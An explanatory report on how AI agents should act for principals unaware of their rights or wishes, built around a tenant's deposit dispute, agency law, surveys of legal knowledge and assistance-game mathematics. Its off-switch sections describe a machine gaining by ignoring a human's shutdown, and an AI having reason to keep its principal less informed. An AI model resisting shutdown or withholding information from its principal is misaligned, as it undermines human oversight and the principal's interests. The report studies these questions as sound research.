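# AI agents acting for people who do not know their rights or their preferences

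## Acting for someone who does not know her rights or wishes

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering her questions. She sets the goal, and the agent chooses the steps, such as searching, writing to other people, filling in forms and making payments. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) lists seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, that have put such agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Delegating to an agent is fairly simple when the person knows what she is entitled to and what she wants, but often she does not. She may never have heard of the right that matters most in her case, or never have thought about the choice her agent is about to make. Her instructions then give the agent little guidance.

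Suppose a tenant in England moves out of her flat, and her landlord offers to return part of the deposit and keep the rest for cleaning. She has given an AI agent access to her email and authority to settle, and has told it only to get the matter sorted out. She does not know that the law may entitle her to more than the landlord is offering, and she has not considered whether she would want to dispute the offer if it did. How should the agent reply to the landlord?

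The law that applies to this hypothetical tenant is real. Landlords in England and Wales must protect a deposit in one of three government-approved schemes. If a landlord has not done so, the tenant can seek compensation of up to three times the deposit's value, as the campaigner Dan Wilson Craw explains in Big Issue's *How landlords pocket money from deposits using unfair tactics* (2026). If the landlord did protect the deposit, the tenant can use the scheme's free dispute service, according to Citizens Advice's *Getting your tenancy deposit back if you rent privately*. So a tenant could thank her landlord for a partial refund without knowing that she might be able to claim more than the whole deposit.

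### Principal, agent and fiduciary

The tenant is the principal, the person for whom an agent acts. The agent could be a solicitor or a friend, but this report is about AI systems that can negotiate, buy, file or sign. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its legal definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. A fiduciary must by law act loyally and carefully for someone who depends on them, as a lawyer must for a client.

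The definition relies heavily on control, which makes it hard to apply to the tenant. She can withdraw the agent's authority whenever she likes, but she cannot tell the agent to pursue a claim she has never heard of.

Her agent is probably not a fiduciary in law, either. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the law treats software as a tool of the person using it. They also think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind an agent, because an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control. They therefore want Congress to impose that duty on developers and deployers. Under their proposal, a company would need the user's consent before its agent took certain high-stakes actions, but not before every action, because having to approve everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

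Most of their proposal concerns conflicts of interest, such as a travel agent that books a more expensive hotel because it is an affiliate. But a loyal agent with nothing to gain from either outcome could still not know whether to accept the landlord's offer on the tenant's behalf. It would still face Kolt's question of whether an agent must give its user information or seek her consent, and if so, in which circumstances and how often.

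### Two kinds of ignorance

An entitlement is something the law or a contract gives the principal, whether or not she knows about it. A preference is how she ranks the possible outcomes, including whether she wants to use an entitlement. The tenant knows neither her entitlements nor her preferences, and each kind of ignorance has a different remedy.

The tenant does not know what she is entitled to, so there is no point in asking her, but the agent can find out. It can check whether a scheme holds her deposit, read the tenancy agreement and compare the landlord's photographs with her own. Some of this takes judgement (landlords and tenants often dispute whether a worn carpet is damage or ordinary wear), but the answer does not depend on what she thinks.

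Only she can know her preferences, and she may not have formed them yet, so the agent cannot look them up in a statute or register. She might prefer less money this week to more money in two months. She might hate arguments, or she might feel that the landlord has cheated her and want the dispute for its own sake.

The agent cannot look up the law and consult the tenant's wishes as two separate tasks, because what she says she wants cannot take account of a right she has never heard of. "Get it sorted out" may mean that she would give up money to avoid a fight, or only that she thinks there is nothing to fight over. The law professor Pauline Kim (1997) made the same point about jobs in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*. Most American workers outside unions and government work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them for a bad reason or for none. Defenders of that rule argued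 that workers could bargain for more security and rarely do, so they must prefer the terms they have. Kim answered that if workers do not know the rule, their failure to bargain around it is not evidence of their true preferences.

*What Workers Want Depends* reports a survey of 121 day labourers, all working in hard conditions, in which those who knew employment law were more likely to want changes at work. People may start to want things once they learn they can have them, or workers who are already discontented may have more reason to read up on the law. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

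A person may also know of a right and choose not to use it. England's Renters' Rights Act, whose main provisions took effect on 1 May 2026, made it easier for tenants to keep pets. Only 14% of the renters in a survey for the TDS Charitable Foundation intended to ask for permission as a result, according to Property Industry Eye's *Most tenants unaware of biggest rental shake up in decades*. Some of the others had presumably not taken in the change, but many people don't want a pet, and an agent that claimed every available entitlement would serve them badly.

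An observer often cannot tell whether someone who makes no claim is content or does not know that she can make one. In Property118's *Deposit disputes remain rare despite rising rents*, Steve Harriott, chief executive of the deposit scheme operator TDS Group, finds it encouraging that more than 99% of tenancies end without a formal dispute, and credits professional letting agents and cooperative tenants. The campaign group Generation Rent interprets the low dispute rate differently. Its *Flaws in deposit protection cost 1 in 5 private renters hundreds* gives the results of a nationally representative survey of 2,000 private renters that the group commissioned. In the survey, 46% did not know that they could challenge deductions through a scheme, and 22% reported unfair deductions, but only 4% had used the formal process. Some landlords would contest the tenants' judgement that the deductions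 were unfair, but the gap is too wide for contentment to explain all of it.

Renters also let deductions go for reasons other than ignorance. Among those who thought a deduction unfair but did not dispute it, 36% expected the process to be slow or unfair, or thought they lacked evidence. Another 26% described an obstacle on the landlord's side, such as a threat to claim more if they went to the scheme. Generation Rent's *One in four renters struggles to retrieve full deposit after tenancy* reports a similar mixture from an earlier survey of 1,375 of its supporters. Of the reasons they gave for not disputing, 18% came down to not knowing their rights, 13% to fear of delay and 11% to doubts about evidence.

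These reasons matter for the agent because several of them are half preference and half fact. A tenant who says that she would rather not dispute may be reporting a dislike of conflict, which is hers to have. She may also be reporting a guess that she would lose, and the agent can check a guess. Figures from one scheme suggest that 77% of tenants who dispute get some of the contested money back and 32% get all of it, as Generation Rent reports. (Tenants with strong cases are probably likelier to dispute, so the odds for a hesitant tenant may be worse.)

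### How common ignorance of rights is

Kim's study remains one of the clearest tests of what people believe the law is, as opposed to what they think it should be. Between August and October 1996, she approached 398 people waiting to file unemployment claims at offices in and around St. Louis, Missouri, and 337 completed her questionnaire, which described eight dismissals. The instructions ruled out any contract or unlawful discrimination, and respondents marked each dismissal lawful or unlawful.

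| Reason for the dismissal | Status in Missouri | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dislike of the employee | Lawful | 89% |
| Mistaken belief that she stole, which she can disprove | Lawful | 87% |
| Hiring someone else for the same job at a lower wage | Lawful | 82% |
| Retaliation for reporting a colleague's theft to a supervisor | Lawful | 79% |
| Lack of work | Lawful | 19% |
| Unsatisfactory performance | Lawful | 8% |
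| Retaliation for refusing to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 10% |
| Retaliation for reporting fire-safety violations to an agency | Unlawful | 9% |

The percentages leave out blank answers, which came to no more than 3% on any question.

The average score was 51%, about what random guessing would produce, but Kim showed that the errors were not random. Respondents thought that the law forbids dismissal without a good reason, and they were right only where that belief matched the rule. They were also hard to correct. Of the 277 who thought it unlawful to replace a worker with a cheaper one, 74% still thought so when the company's manual reserved the right to dismiss "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". This suggests that a sentence of plain text may not be enough to correct a principal's mistake about her rights.

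Most of Kim's respondents had just lost a job, and she acknowledged that some may have marked what they wished the law were. Her sample did not include new entrants to the labour market or people who move straight from one job to the next. Her later surveys, reported in *Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999), found remarkably similar patterns in New York and California, so the results are unlikely to be specific to one place.

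Kim's workers made the opposite mistake to the tenant's, believing they had more rights than they did. An agent acting for one of them would have to tell her she was wrong, and if it took her view of the law on trust, it might threaten a lawsuit she would lose. British consumers make the same kind of mistake. *Wrong about Rights*, a study by Pascoe Pleasence, Nigel Balmer and Catrina Denvir, used answers to questions about hypothetical problems in the 2010–2012 Civil and Social Justice Survey in England and Wales. People got 71% of the questions right on rented housing and 66% on employment, but only 34% on consumer law, which is well below chance, according to Ulster University's summary of the same title. The likely cause is that shops routinely refund purchases that customers merely regret, though the law doesn't require it, and customers assume they have a right to the refund.

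An agent would learn very little about how well the tenant knows her rights from her confidence or her years of renting. According to that summary, people who had had a consumer problem and said they mostly or completely knew their rights scored no better than people who made no such claim. Renters also knew no more about housing law than other people did, though people with jobs did know more about employment law.

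*The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Volume 2* (Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues, 2024) used 15 questions about everyday civil law in the Australian state of Victoria and found fairly high levels of knowledge overall. According to Victoria Law Foundation's *PULS answers*, three of the questions concerned renting, including whether a landlord may enter for routine repairs without first telling the tenant (the answer is no). Younger people, people in financial distress and people who mainly spoke a language other than English at home differed from others in their knowledge.

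Answering a question about the law is easier than noticing that one's own problem is a legal one. In The Lawyer Mag's *Victorian Law Foundation survey reveals gap in legal knowledge among Victorians*, Hugh McDonald of the Victoria Law Foundation said that 66% of the survey's roughly 6,000 respondents did not see a legal side to their situation. *Informed Citizens?*, by Denvir, Balmer and Buck, drew on a survey of 10,537 adults in England and Wales and found that most people with a problem had not been aware of their rights at the time. A person in that position will not ask her agent about the law, because she does not realize that it applies to her problem.

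Publicity helps people at least recognise a law. The polls on the Renters' Rights Act seem to conflict, but they asked different questions. Property Reporter's *Most renters support the Renters' Rights Act* (2026) reports that 85% of private renters told Ipsos in early April 2026 that they had heard of the Act. In the TDS Charitable Foundation survey, taken shortly before 1 May, 69% had either never heard of it or were unsure what it meant, according to Property Industry Eye. The same survey found that 78% did not know of the tribunal that hears challenges to above-market rent increases, which matters more to a tenant facing an increase than the name of the Act. Property118's *Six in 10 tenants back Renters' Rights Act protections* (2026) reports that Barclays found the share of tenants who said they understood the Act had risen from 19% in October to 60% once it was in force. That is a large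 change in seven months, but it measures what tenants say they understand, which in the consumer study was no guide to what people knew.

### Four answers and where they part

An agent in the tenant's case has four broad options. It can infer what the law gives her and what she would want, and act on that estimate without checking. It can ask her a question and act on her answer. It can tell before asking, giving her the facts she lacks and then letting her decide. Or it can use a conservative default, a fixed cautious step for cases of doubt, such as waiting or preserving her claim.

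The choice among them depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is whether the tenant already has a settled preference or will form one only when somebody presents the choice to her. If she forms it then, the agent's wording may influence what she wants. The second is how far an agent can manipulate her answers by bypassing her judgement instead of informing it, and whether asking her is any safeguard if it can. The third is whether she can tell that her agent has served her badly. If the agent accepts the landlord's offer and never mentions the larger claim, she gets some money back quickly and without a quarrel, and she may well recommend the agent to her friends.

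## Acting, asking and waiting as one decision problem

Comparing the four answers requires a common scale. Researchers who model machine assistants use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the principal. They rank courses of action by expected utility, which is the average utility across everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. Acting, asking and waiting then become options in a single decision. Asking has drawbacks, but it also has a value of information, which is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its choice.

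### Assistance games

The usual model is the assistance game, in which a machine serves a person's goal without fully knowing what that goal is. Most current work builds on the version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goal by watching what she does. In the cooperative version, she knows the machine is learning from her, and she can help it learn.

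The game has two players, a human and a robot, and starts with a randomly chosen situation and goal. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the situation and knows how likely each goal was. In every round, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, measured by the human's goal. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn the human's goal and the human a reason to teach it, even though neither was instructed to.

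Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values each paperclip at a weight between 0 and 1, and each staple at the remainder. Suppose her weight on paperclips is 0.52, a very slight preference. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was still choosing this way would infer a weight between 0.5 and 1, guess the middle, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 0.52 × 90 = 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that interprets this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

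She can give that hint only because she knows that her weight is 0.52. The founding assumption of assistance games is that the human knows her own goal from the start and only the machine has to learn it.

Ten years later, researchers still assume that the human knows what she wants. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the assistant faces about 10^400 possible goals, but the human player knows which one is hers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves that in some games a robot can identify the human's goal from a single move, if she knows the goal and chooses her move to reveal it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preference can change from round to round, but she observes the new one each time before she acts.

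One exception is *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), which models a person who is still finding out what she likes by trying things. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that being unsure which goal a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

The assumption fails for the tenant in two ways, because she may not have a preference yet and she does not know the relevant law. Assistance games can fairly easily model her ignorance of the law as an error in how she answers questions. A missing preference is much harder to model, so the calculations below suppose that she has one and would report it honestly if the agent asked the right question.

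### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a machine has a reason to let a person overrule it. The game models shutdown, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that it fits any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human.

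The machine is considering one action, whose value to the principal is U. She knows U, but the machine has only a belief about how likely each value is. The machine can act, which yields U; do nothing, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for her answer, which yields U if she approves and 0 if she refuses.

Write π(U) for the chance that she approves when the value is U. Refusals contribute nothing, so the expected value of asking is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the machine's belief. Without asking, the machine would act if the average value of acting were positive and otherwise do nothing, so its best result is whichever is larger, E[U] or 0. The gain from asking is the difference:

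Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose first that she always judges correctly, approving when U is zero or more and refusing when it is negative. Asking then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Acting does worse than asking when U is negative, and doing nothing does worse when U is positive. Otherwise each does as well as asking. Since asking is never worse in any single case, it cannot be worse on average, so Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the machine thinks that both a good and a bad result are possible, even if it is 99% sure of a good one.

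Δ can also be written as the smaller of two amounts, which is easier to apply. The first is the harm that her refusals prevent, which is the advantage of asking over acting. The second is the benefit that her approvals let through, which is the advantage of asking over doing nothing.

This all depends on her judging correctly. If she sometimes approves harmful proposals or refuses good ones, asking lets her mistakes affect what the machine does, and Δ can be negative. This is clearest when the machine already knows U exactly, because her answer cannot improve its choice and might make it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows well enough what it should do.

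Most cases are less extreme. When the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how sharply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very unsure and her answers follow the truth closely. The second term is what the machine would lose if her corrections were random. If her answer is the same whatever U is, the first term is zero and asking cannot help.

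A machine therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's utilities from 30 error-prone comparisons and then chose between acting, deferring to her and doing nothing. Machines that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some of the runs, while a machine that held only a single best estimate never did. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and increasingly so as the number of options grows, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

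This literature calls a principal who misjudges U "irrational" or "suboptimal". Those are odd words for the tenant, since anyone who believed they had no further claim would take the money. The function π records only how often she approves, so it does not distinguish a missing fact from a failure of reasoning. The two need different remedies. The tenant might judge well once she knew the law, but no information from the car would make the toddler a good judge of its driving.

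### The tenant's offer in numbers

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the tenant having a valid claim to more than the landlord is offering and, independently, 0.5 to her being willing to dispute the offer. If both are true, accepting is worth −700, because it gives up money she would have pursued. Otherwise accepting is worth +300, because she gets her money soon and loses nothing she would have pursued. Waiting, or leaving the offer open, is worth 0. These figures are invented, and in practice an offer might lapse while the agent waits.

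The chance that both conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts outright | 0.4 × (−700) + 0.6 × 300 | −100 |
| Waits | | 0 |
| Asks "shall I accept?" of a tenant who thinks she has no claim | 0.4 × (−700) + 0.6 × 300 | −100 |
| Looks up the law, then decides | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 300 | 60 |
| Asks "if you were owed more, would you dispute it?", then decides | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 300 | 150 |
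| Looks up the law, tells her, then asks | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 300 | 180 |

If the agent asks "Shall I accept?", a tenant who thinks she has no claim will always say yes, because she sees no reason to refuse. Asking therefore has the same result as accepting without asking, which is worth −100. If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to wait, which is worth 0, so Δ is −100 − 0 = −100. Even though she consented, the tenant is worse off than if the agent had left the landlord's email unanswered.

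Looking up the law helps only if it shows that she has no claim, in which case the agent can accept and collect 300. If the claim is valid, accepting would average 0.5 × (−700) + 0.5 × 300 = −200, so the agent waits and gets 0. Although the agent now knows that she is owed money, waiting is its best option in the game because it does not know her wishes.

The hypothetical question works the same way. If she would not dispute, the agent can accept regardless of what the law is, and gets 300. If she would dispute, accepting averages 0.8 × (−700) + 0.2 × 300 = −500, so the agent waits.

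The question is worth more than the search here only because the agent was less sure of her wishes than of the law. If the two probabilities were swapped, the search would be worth 150 and the question 60. Having both pieces of information is worth 180, which is 30 less than the 210 obtained by adding their separate values. The difference comes from the one case in ten where she has no claim and would not have disputed anyway. In that case, either fact alone would have been enough for the agent to accept, so learning the second gains nothing.

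When the agent tells her the law and then asks, she judges correctly, as the theorem assumes the principal does. Her approvals allow a benefit of 0.6 × 300 = 180, and her refusals prevent a harm of 0.4 × 700 = 280. The smaller of the two is 180, which is also the most any policy can achieve with these payoffs.

Real tenants fall between total ignorance and full knowledge. Wängberg and colleagues showed that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the value of asking is the benefit from good proposals the person approves minus the harm from bad proposals the person approves by mistake. If the tenant always approves a good settlement and approves a bad one with probability m, asking "shall I accept?" is worth 180 − 280m. This is better than waiting only if m is below about 0.64, and better than looking up the law in silence only if m is below about 0.43.

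In Generation Rent's survey, 46% of renters did not know they could challenge deductions. If m were 0.46, the plain question would be worth about 51, slightly less than the silent search. Different payoffs would change the thresholds, but they would not make the plain question worth asking for a tenant who always says yes.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead has the human and the AI each see a different part of the situation before the AI chooses whether to act, ask or do nothing. They still share the same goal, the human still reasons perfectly, and asking still carries no penalty, but the best AI sometimes acts without asking.

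Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which kind it has. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code is worth the following:

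| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, she learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, approving would average (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, approving averages (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The two versions are equally likely, so the expected value is 1.

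The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then yields an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. When the AI asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 5/2. The overall value is (1 + 5/2)/2 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. If the AI asked about everything, she could not infer the type of code from being asked, and the improvement comes from that inference.

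Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the AI knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can safely decide alone. If the human has this knowledge, the AI can always ask without losing anything. The AI never needs to ask if it has this knowledge itself, because it can predict how the human would answer.

Full communication from either the human or the AI has the same effect, because a party who shares everything it has seen no longer knows anything that the other does not. The party who receives the information can then decide. In the file example, this would let them run the code only in the two good cases, for a value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

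The tenant and her agent start out like the pair in the file example. The agent can learn the law and only she can report her wishes, so one of them should tell the other something before either decides. The agent can tell her about the claim and let her choose. Or she can tell the agent whether she would dispute a larger sum, and the agent can check the law and then choose. Both options are worth 180. Mathematically, telling her about the claim before asking what she wants is no better than asking her a well-chosen question and searching the law.

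Any advantage must come from how reliably each message conveys its information. A tenant who is told about her claim may not believe it, just as the company manual did not correct most of the mistaken workers in Kim's study. Her answer to a hypothetical question about a dispute she has never considered may also poorly predict what she would do in a real one.

Partial communication is less predictable. Garber and colleagues built a variant of the file example with three operating system versions. When the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the best AI always asks. When she sees the whole number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. A better-informed principal may therefore get fewer questions and better results, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent respects her.

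They also considered a human who infers nothing from the fact that the AI is asking. Extra information can make such a person worse off, so even an AI that shares her goal can have a reason to keep her less informed.

### What a question costs

A principal usually delegates a task to save time, and each question the agent asks reduces the time saved. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. They argue that when questions burden the owner, the best machine will sometimes act without asking even though it is unsure.

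Freedman and Gleave also looked at games with more than one round. Suppose the machine has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. The machine would do better if it could ignore her, stay on and propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. The tenant needs the same choice of answers, because her "no" to a settlement could mean that the agent should press for more or that it should leave the landlord alone.

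The tenant example shows how the burden of answering questions changes the order of steps. Suppose each question reduces her payoff by c and legal searches are free. The agent should search first. If she has no claim, it accepts without asking her. If she has one, telling her and asking yields 0.5 × 300 − c, compared with 0 for waiting, so the agent should ask as long as c is below 150. The whole policy is worth 180 − 0.8c, because the agent asks her in only eight cases out of ten.

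If the search also has a cost, k, the agent could instead ask the hypothetical question first and search only if she says she would dispute. This is worth 180 − c − 0.5k, and searching first is worth 180 − 0.8c − k, so the question should come first only if a search costs more than 0.4 times as much as a question. When the agent is software that can read a statute in seconds and the tenant is busy moving house, the search will nearly always cost less than the question.

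Penalising a machine for asking questions also makes its overconfidence more damaging. Without a penalty, a machine that is certain of a principal's wishes, and trusts her judgement, is indifferent between asking her and acting. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any penalty, however small, it will never ask, even if she judges perfectly. They conclude that a principal who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise the machine for sending messages.

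Some developers penalise asking questions. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help a person through a series of tasks, scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, the same as a robot that is right 60% of the time and never asks. This score may be reasonable when every mistake is small, but it would be a bad measure for the tenant's agent because it counts a clumsy email to the landlord and a surrendered claim as one error each.

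A cost can do even more harm when the machine knows something the principal does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will fall, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. She values a safe retrieval at +430 and a hazardous one at −840, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The expected value by her estimate is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve.

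The robot knows about the bracket but expects her to say yes. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack comes down. She would stop the retrieval only if her own estimate of the chance of a hazard were above 34%.

The result changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question is then a warning, and an operator who cares about the damage stops the retrieval whatever she believed before. The robot puts the chance that she would care at 0.5, so the expected gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Tong calculates that asking is worthwhile if that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%.

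Tong's robot can only ask or stay silent, whereas an agent that writes English can explain what it has found. The agent should still ask sparingly, because a tenant who gets a request for approval with every email will probably stop reading the requests, and may approve the one that matters as quickly as the rest.

The operator can also learn over repeated rounds. Tong shows that if the harmful action keeps producing signs of harm, such as toppled stacks, the operator's estimate of the danger will eventually rise far enough for her to step in. The tenant would get no such evidence from a bad settlement, because the money would arrive as promised.

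## The case for inferring what the principal is owed and wants

An agent that could work out the law and the tenant's wishes by itself would never need to interrupt her. Avoiding interruptions is much of what people hope for when they delegate, and a tenant in the middle of a move may not welcome even one well-chosen question. Asking can also give the agent worse information than inferring would, because people often describe their wishes badly, and a tenant who does not know her rights may say yes to "shall I accept?"

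### How agency law reads an instruction

Human agents have always had to infer what their principals want. The fiduciary law scholar Sitkoff (2013) points out that a principal can rarely spell out in advance what her agent should do in every situation. Under the Restatement, Kolt explains, an agent must therefore interpret the principal's words, her conduct and the situation she has put the agent in, and "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Sometimes this means departing from what she literally said.

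*The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) argues that a principal may also be vague on purpose, because she expects the agent's training to put it in a better position to decide when the time comes. On that reading, the tenant who says "get it sorted out" is trusting her agent to know more about deposits than she does, and a string of questions would return to her the decisions she wanted it to make.

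The agent's discretion has limits. DeMott argues that the duty of loyalty forbids an agent to exploit gaps in its instructions for its own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. Kolt notes that in some circumstances the agent must also ask the principal for clarification.

These rules bind human agents, and courts probably would not apply them to the tenant's software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, still find the rules useful for specifying what goals engineers should meet and what harms they should avoid, while leaving the choice of methods to the engineers.

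The legal approach works best when almost everyone wants the same thing. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent could book a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. A reasonable agent would infer an unstated limit on the layover, because few travellers would put up with such a wait to save a little money. But reasonable tenants disagree about whether a few hundred pounds is worth a dispute, so the agent needs evidence about this tenant.

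### Past choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang, two economists at Monash University, tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed results from 267 of them. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, while the screen showed statistics such as the average payment. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Their payment could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write the instructions well.

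Finally, she made her own choices in 13 new pairs, not knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. For each person, they set up one agent that saw her first 13 choices and another that saw only her instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. The researchers also tried giving agents other kinds of information.

| What the predictor had to work with | New choices it predicted correctly |
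|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices were enough to match the instructions people wrote, provided the choices came from the more revealing pairs rather than the easy ones. The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

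The agent with written instructions did worst for people whose choices did not follow a simple rule. Some of the choices tested for a well-known inconsistency. A person might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter, so standard theory predicts that she will prefer the smaller prize both times. For each such inconsistency, up to four, accuracy fell by about 4.1 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with past choices.

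The averages do not show how much people differed. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of people and the instructions for 28%, with no difference for the other 27%. When Ellis and Huang let people pick an agent, 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked that one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A developer therefore cannot rely on each principal to choose the better way for her agent to learn about her.

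Combining both kinds of evidence doesn't avoid the problem either. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, an agent that had seen both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A principal might therefore get a different decision depending on which company's model she used.

This is good evidence that people are poor at writing instructions, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without them. An agent that saw thirteen of a person's choices did nine points better than one that knew nothing about her, and three points better than one that had her instructions. On the hard pairs, the agent that saw her choices was still wrong 31% of the time. Those errors may not matter much, since the two lotteries in a hard pair were worth similar amounts on average, but the tenant could lose a lot from a wrong guess.

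Results outside lotteries vary. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for building "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people from their answers to hundreds of questions. Across 17 tasks, the twins predicted 72% of people's answers, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when repeating their own answers. Some of the error therefore comes from people's inconsistency, which no agent could eliminate. But in one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices.

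The tenant example shows how accurate a guess would need to be. Suppose the agent has confirmed that she has a valid claim, and thinks it equally likely that she would or would not dispute the offer. It guesses her wishes correctly with probability b, and accepts whenever it guesses that she would let the matter drop. With the payoffs used earlier, this is worth

0.5b × 300 − 0.5(1 − b) × 700 = 500b − 350

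Guessing is worth no more than waiting at 70% accuracy, and at 74% it is worth 20. Telling her about the claim and asking is worth 150, minus the burden of the question, so guessing at 74% accuracy is better only if that burden is above 130. If every payoff were a hundred times smaller, as in a disagreement over a few pounds, the threshold would drop to 1.3, and the burden of an interruption could easily exceed that. The case for inference is therefore strongest in the many small decisions that make up most errands.

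### How well AI systems work out entitlements

Inferring what the principal is owed is more like research than guesswork. The agent has to find the rule that applies, match it to the facts of the principal's case, and notice which facts are missing.

Finding the rule is difficult for AI systems. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI systems with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The questions covered practical matters such as eligibility, deadlines and fees, in areas such as health and social protection. Each question had eight options, and an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right, and the average was 61%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

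Liu and colleagues then repeated the questions each system had got wrong, this time giving it the official page that contained the answer. The systems got fewer than 5% of them wrong again. This let the researchers trace 72% of the original errors to a failure to obtain the page. In about half of those cases the system had not searched, and in the rest it had searched but missed the page.

Companies have since released stronger models, so current agents probably do better. Making an agent search every time would not be enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question and came last, with 45%.

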